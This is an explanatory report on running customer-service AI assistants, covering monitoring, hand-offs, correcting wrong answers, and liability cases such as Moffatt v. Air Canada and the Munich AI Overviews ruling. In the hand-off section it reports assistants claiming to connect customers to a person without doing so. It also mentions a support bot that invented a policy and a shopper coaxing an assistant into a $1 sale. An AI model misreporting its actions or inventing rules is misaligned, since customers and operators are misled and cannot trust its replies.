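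1. **Log every answer.** The record contains the question, the search queries, the retrieved passages, the version of each document, the versions of the model and prompt, and the answer. If the assistant uses other systems, the record also includes each request and its result. Nubank masks sensitive details in these records, restricts access to them and limits how long it keeps them.
2. **Review a random sample every week.** Reviewers compare each answer with the current rules and the customer's order. They also review complaints but count them separately. If 40 of 100 complaints involve a wrong answer, this does not mean that 40% of all answers are wrong.
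3. **Review more chats on high-risk topics.** If an error affects one chat in 100, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. A dangerous error about batteries could therefore go unnoticed for weeks unless reviewers take a separate sample of chats about batteries.
4. **Track abstentions and repeat contacts by topic.** Suppose 900 customers ask about deliveries and 100 about refunds, and 10% of each group come back. If repeat contact about refunds then rises to 30%, the overall figure only goes from 10% to 12%, which is easy to overlook.

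*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) notes that a sudden rise in abstentions can reveal a new gap in the company's data. A fall may be an improvement, or it may mean the assistant has started guessing.

Detailed logs help a company work out who should fix a problem. Airbnb's support assistant logs each decision separately and records why it had to fall back on a cautious reply, according to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*. Engineers need to fix a system that took too long to respond, while the people responsible for the rules need to look at cases where no permitted action suited the customer.

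T-Tech continued its reviews after release. Over 19 days, reviewers found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 chats (12%), including minor faults such as advice that did not fit the customer's problem. In an earlier sample of 722, 0.7% had a critical error. In T-Tech's comparisons before release, reviewers did not know which system had written an answer, and an error counted only if at least three of five reviewers chose the same category.

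Support workers' replies can also reveal gaps in the knowledge base. Stoianov and colleagues had a language model compare 8,680 factual claims in workers' replies with the documents and customer records that the assistant could use. The model found full support for only 75% of the claims. About half of the rest depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete, so writing more help articles would not have been enough.

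### When to hand over a chat

An assistant should pass a chat to a person in any of four situations:

- The customer asks for a person. The assistant should not insist on another attempt first.
- The assistant has failed repeatedly, for example if the customer has rejected two answers or asked the same question three times.
- A wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a swollen battery. For such questions, the abstention threshold may be so high that the assistant should never answer.
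- The assistant lacks the authority to help, for example because only a support worker may approve a late refund.

The best evidence on hand-offs comes from a randomized experiment with 647 Taobao support workers in August 2024, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An assistant handled some simple chats while a worker supervised and could take over at any time. Software also passed a chat to the worker if it detected a frustrated customer or a problem beyond the assistant's abilities. The researchers matched each of the assistant's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker had handled from the start.

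| Reason for hand-off | Chats | Length of chat | Same problem within seven days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the assistant could not solve | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker decided to step in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (significant only at the 10% level) | −0.52 |
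| No hand-off | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

(The changes in length are exact conversions of the paper's logarithmic estimates.)

Technical hand-offs, made when the assistant reached the limit of its abilities, took extra time but did not lower either measure of quality. Results were much worse when the software waited for signs of frustration before handing over the chat. These hand-offs came later, and workers wrote fewer messages after them, 8.9 on average compared with 10.0 after a technical hand-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into chats they think they can no longer save.

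The table probably exaggerates the harm of a late hand-off. The software selected chats in which the customer was already unhappy, while the matched chats included many satisfied customers, so part of the difference might remain even if the worker had stepped in earlier. The experiment also assigned workers at random but did not randomize when chats were handed over. Even so, a company has little to gain from waiting until a customer is angry, and handing over the chat after a second failed attempt is a sensible rule to test.

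The software, rather than the model's wording, should control the hand-off. Otherwise the assistant may write "I'll connect you with a colleague" without connecting the customer to anyone. Airbnb made hand-off a separate action that the system records and checks. In a live test, replies that referred the customer to a person fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and softer suggestions of a hand-off fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. The number of actual hand-offs stayed about the same, which suggests that many of the earlier offers hadn't connected the customer to a person.

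Sometimes the assistant needs only a decision from a worker. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a way for software to ask a person one question with fixed options and then continue. A shop's assistant could ask, "Approve an $80 refund two days after the deadline?" If nobody replies in time, the assistant must not treat the silence as approval.

### What the support worker needs

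Customers dislike having to start again. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) distinguishes a warm transfer, in which the next person receives the background, from a cold transfer, in which they don't. In the authors' survey, customers said they preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait, but the survey did not measure how customers behaved.

The prospect of a transfer can also put people off using a chatbot at all. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* describes online experiments with financial incentives in which people chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. A main reason was that they were reluctant to start with a service that might fail and pass them on. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

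For a chat about opened headphones, the worker could receive this note:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Customer's own words | "I opened the box. Can I still return the headphones?" |
| Facts from the order system | Ordered December 28, delivered January 3 |
| What the assistant told the customer | She has 30 days to return unused items |
| What it tried | Searched the returns policy and the headphones page |
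| Reason for the hand-off | Found no rule on opened boxes |
| Suggested next step | Ask the returns manager |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a similar package and advises labelling the next step as a suggestion. The worker also needs to know what the assistant told the customer, to correct a mistake or keep a promise. A model can summarize a chat wrongly, so the note should link to the full conversation.

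If nobody is available, the assistant should say so and give the hours when people are. It can also take a message and say when the customer will get a reply. Brinsa cites a New Yorker who spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's automated phone system just to leave a message about a prescription. Under New York City's proposed rules on access to a person, a message with a callback time is one acceptable alternative.

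The shop should store the message with the hand-off note so the worker who replies has the background. It should also treat the time of the message as the time of the request. Otherwise, a customer who writes on the last day of her refund period could lose the refund because the shop was closed. A customer who reports a swollen battery needs help before morning, so the assistant needs safety instructions that an expert has already approved.

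### After discovering a wrong answer

Suppose that on January 26 a reviewer reads the chat with the customer who ordered headphones on December 28 and sees that the assistant wrongly refused her refund. The shop should respond in this order:

1. **Stop the answer.** The shop sends all questions about refunds for December orders to support workers. It does this before anyone knows the cause, because each further answer could harm another customer. It also deletes any stored copies of the wrong answer.
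2. **Fix the source.** The log shows that the search found only the new policy. Somebody had removed the old one from the index on January 1, although it still applied to December orders. The returns manager restores it with the correct dates and checks whether the same thing happened to other policies.
3. **Find the affected customers.** Searching for the wrong sentence would miss many of them, because the assistant words its answers differently each time. Instead, the shop looks for answers that relied on the new policy and compares them with order dates. It might find 600 such answers, 90 of them about December orders. Some customers may not have been signed in, so the shop also puts a notice on its returns page.
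4. **Correct the harm.** Of the 90 customers, 50 may have received a refund anyway. A support worker writes to the other 40, explains the mistake and tells them how to return their purchases. Some may have only a few days left or have missed the deadline while relying on the assistant's answer, so the shop gives them all extra time.
5. **Add a test.** The customer's question joins the set that the shop runs after every change, along with a matching one about an order under the new policy. Once the assistant passes both tests, it can answer refund questions about December orders again, and reviewers check a larger sample of those answers for the next few weeks.

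## Legal responsibility for wrong answers

A company that corrects its assistant's mistakes and makes up for the harm is unlikely to end up in court over them. If it refuses, the customer may sue, and the company will have to explain why it should not be held responsible for what its own software wrote. The best-known such case concerns an airline refund of a few hundred dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

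The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family.

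The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date by completing a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow claims after the trip. The decision does not establish what caused the contradiction, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The case is therefore not evidence that a language model invented the rule, since an employee may have written the reply.

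Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars for the outbound flight and 845.38 for the return, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the policy page. The two sides did not reach an agreement.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct information was on the website, and that its tariff (the airline's contract terms) protected it. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that cause a loss. Moffatt had to prove five things:

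1. **Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.** It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **The statement was untrue or misleading.** The policy page contradicted the chatbot's reply.
3. **Air Canada was negligent.** Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline did not explain why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.
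4. **Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.** A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. **Moffatt lost money as a result.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

Rivers took Air Canada's argument about agents to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada's argument about the tariff failed because the company described the terms without providing a copy.

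Damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position of somebody who had never received the wrong answer. With bereavement fares of $380 each way, plus taxes and charges, the two flights would have cost $979.48. Rivers subtracted this from the $1,630.36 that Moffatt had paid, according to the decision, and awarded $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

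### How much weight the ruling carries

A small-claims ruling settles only one dispute and does not bind courts in British Columbia or elsewhere. Rivers also had little evidence in this case and decided it from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In an email to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

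Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that the ruling does not bind South African courts but that its reasoning could plausibly persuade them. As of October 2026, they knew of no reported South African case about a chatbot.

The finding that a company is responsible for its own website is likely to apply in other cases, because it doesn't depend on how the software works. The finding of negligence is less likely to, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken any care. A company that had tested its assistant, kept its policies up to date and corrected errors quickly might convince a court that it had been careful, even though one answer was wrong. It could still be liable, since some consumer laws prohibit misleading statements whether or not the company was careless.

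Regulators can use such laws without waiting for a customer to sue. In October 2026, New York City was suing CarGurus, a website for comparing cars, mainly for allegedly lying about dealership prices, as Kalmowitz (2026) reports in *CarGurus Sued By New York City For Allegedly Lying About Dealership Prices*. The city also accuses the company of using a misleading AI chatbot, according to the city's own announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

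### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Companies often respond to complaints about wrong answers by saying that the user could have checked the sources. A regional court in Munich addressed this argument on May 28, 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google's AI writes in response to searches (LG München I, 2026).

Two related publishing companies complained about Google's AI overview for a search that combined their shop's name with the German word for "scam". Google's search box had suggested that search. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other tricks, but it had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

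Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and therefore, like an ordinary search engine, had to act only after somebody reported an obvious violation. The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement. The AI had summarized the results in its own words and structure and had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over claims the pages did not contain, so limiting Google's liability would have left a gap in the publishers' protection.

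Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that readers might be able to check, but held that this does not normally remove liability for a false statement. They compared the overview with a newspaper's front page. Many people read only the headline, so a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, whatever the article inside adds. The overview also made a complete claim by itself, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

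The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is an interim injunction, which a later judgment can replace. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on June 15 that Google was set to appeal. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with a second German decision that took a different approach. In both cases, much depended on whether the AI's output counted as the provider's own statement.

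A company with its own assistant would find it even harder than Google to present itself as a neutral intermediary, because its assistant uses documents that the company writes and can correct, while Google summarizes pages that other people wrote.

The ruling is most relevant to a company whose assistant makes a false claim about another business, for example that a competitor's headphones have caught fire. It does not show that a customer could win damages. The publishers wanted Google to stop making false claims about them, and the German rule that the court applied did not require them to prove that Google was at fault. A customer who lost money would usually have to prove more, as Moffatt did.

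### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer, but how much less depends on its wording and placement. A line under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes does not help the customer identify which reply is wrong, whereas a notice beside a refund answer can direct them to the order confirmation and state that the deadline there is binding.

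A clear warning might have helped Google, since the Munich judges mentioned that there was none. It probably would not have been enough, given their remark about a summary that nobody can rely on. A company that advertises its assistant as the quickest way to get an answer will have the same difficulty if it later argues that no sensible customer would have believed the assistant.

Contract terms are another possible defence. An entire-agreement clause, for instance, states that the written contract is the whole agreement, so earlier statements do not count. A participant in the email discussion of Moffatt, quoted by Daly, wondered whether Air Canada had relied on such a clause and whether it would hold up against a consumer. The tribunal did not have to decide this because it never saw the terms. Many countries restrict clauses that take away consumers' rights, so a term that a company can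 enforce against another business may not be enforceable against a customer.

A disclaimer doesn't help a company much with an error it already knows about. Air Canada told Moffatt in February 2023 that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If an airline left such a reply in place for another year, a general warning would hardly show that it had taken reasonable care. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, recommends both working on a tool's accuracy and warning consumers about its limitations.

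### When the customer could have seen the error

There is still a good case for limiting liability when an error was easy to see. Suppose a shopper spends an hour persuading an assistant to "agree" to sell $300 headphones for $1. The shopper knows that this is not the shop's price, and making the shop honour the $1 offer would reward the trick. The shopper also hasn't relied on the answer in the way that a claim of negligent misrepresentation requires.

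The argument can also cover honest customers. An assistant may tell a customer that she has until March 30 to return her headphones while the order page, open beside the chat, shows January 27. She can notice the conflict in seconds, but the shop cannot have a person read every reply before it goes out. If the shop had to pay for every such mistake, it might withdraw an assistant that gives most people correct answers, or make it refuse so many questions that it becomes useless. On this view, the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most easily.

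However, that principle often favors holding the company responsible. If 5,000 customers receive the same wrong answer from an outdated page and each spends one minute checking it, they spend about 83 hours in total, while the company could correct the page in one hour. Customers would also have to check the correct answers, because they don't know which ones are wrong.

Moffatt's case shows that a customer may be able to check an answer and still not easily see that it is wrong. The policy page was one click away, but nothing in the chatbot's reply suggested that it contradicted the page. When Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, customers had no real policy to compare it with.

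A fair limit would therefore cover errors that are obvious from the answer itself or from something the customer has already seen, but not errors that only research would reveal. For cases in between, courts in many countries can divide the loss between two careless parties. The tribunal did not discuss this option in Moffatt.

### Duties already in force and duties only proposed

Some rules apply even if every answer is correct. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

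| Rule | Status | What it means for a customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | In force since August 2, 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | In force since August 2, 2026; older systems had until December 2 | Software must be able to recognize generated content as such |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | In application since June 19, 2026 | Consumers buying financial services at a distance can ask for a person |
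| New York City's rule on automated customer service | Proposed October 20, 2026 | Disclosure, timely help and a route to a person |
| New York City's UNCAP Act | Bill introduced November 12, 2026 | The city could act against unconscionable practices more quickly |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI systems of every risk class. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, its only extension under Article 50 was for marking generated content. Chatbot disclosure had no grace period, though some companies may believe that the amendments postponed everything.

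According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duty to disclose falls on the provider. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A shop that builds its own assistant is probably the provider, but one that buys a finished assistant may not be. Putting the notice in the first message takes so little effort that a shop has little reason to argue about whether it is the provider.

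Telling customers that they are talking to an AI does not protect a company from claims over wrong answers. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) noted that the AI Act's complaint procedure exists alongside the remedies in other European and national laws. Article 50 of the Act, which requires the disclosure, does not give customers a right to a correct answer or to a conversation with a person.

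Directive 2023/2673 gives customers the right to deal with a person only when a trader uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a financial service. The right applies mainly before the customer signs the contract, and it does not cover questions about products such as headphones.

New York City's proposal would go much further. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wants automated customer service to help people in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI could make this worse. The rule would also cover ordinary phone menus, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

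According to Brinsa, a business would break the rule if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gave people irrelevant or wrong information, or sent them to menus that did not address their problem, so a single wrong answer would probably not be enough to break it. If a business offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the business proved otherwise. The standard way to reach a person is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is too long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address or a contact form.

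The proposal would also make businesses count the interactions they resolved without such a transfer, and the interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would make it harder to present high containment as success. But as Brinsa points out, the required logs would not show whether the person who took over solved the problem.

None of this is law yet. The public can comment on the proposal until December, and the department may still change it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November 17, explains that the department can already demand documents and sue over deceptive practices, and that a court can order a company to stop, repay customers and pay penalties. The department must currently complete a lengthy rulemaking process before it can act against a practice as "unconscionable",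 but the UNCAP Act would change that.

### Records for a dispute

Air Canada lost part of its case because it brought so little evidence. It gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence to contradict Moffatt's $380 and used that amount. The evidence of what the chatbot said came from Moffatt's screenshot. If a customer's screenshot leaves out part of the conversation, a company without its own record has no good way to show what is missing.

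Asking the assistant the same question again does not reliably show what it said before. In the Munich case, searches on January 20 and January 26 produced differently worded overviews, and Google later pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared. The court still accepted that it had appeared, based on emails with the overviews attached and a printed results page. Asking the model to explain an old answer is also unreliable, because it will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is the correct one.

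The logs that a company keeps for monitoring contain much of what it needs. For a legal dispute, it should be able to produce the following:

| Question in the dispute | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the customer see? | The whole conversation with times, including links, notices and any offer of a person |
| Why did the assistant give that answer? | The retrieved passages, the document versions, the instructions and the model version |
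| Was the answer wrong? | The policy in force that day and the customer's order |
| Which terms applied? | The contract as it stood when the customer accepted it |
| Did the company take reasonable care? | Test results, reviews, earlier complaints about the same answer and the dates of corrections |
| What did the customer lose? | Prices, payments and any refund or voucher that the company offered |

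These records can also be used against a company. If they show that ten customers reported the same wrong answer in March and nobody corrected it until June, they are good evidence of negligence. That is a reason to act on complaints quickly. Deleting the records once a dispute has begun can lead a court to assume that they were unfavorable to the company.

WilmerHale advises companies to decide, before a regulator contacts them, who will respond and which records to preserve. Companies also need to decide how long to keep those records. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022 and received a decision 15 months later, in February 2024. A company that deletes all chats after 90 days would have lost its copy long before then, but keeping every chat forever needlessly exposes customers' personal data. A company can set a normal deletion date that takes account of the time limits for legal claims,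 and suspend deletion of a chat as soon as the customer disputes the answer.
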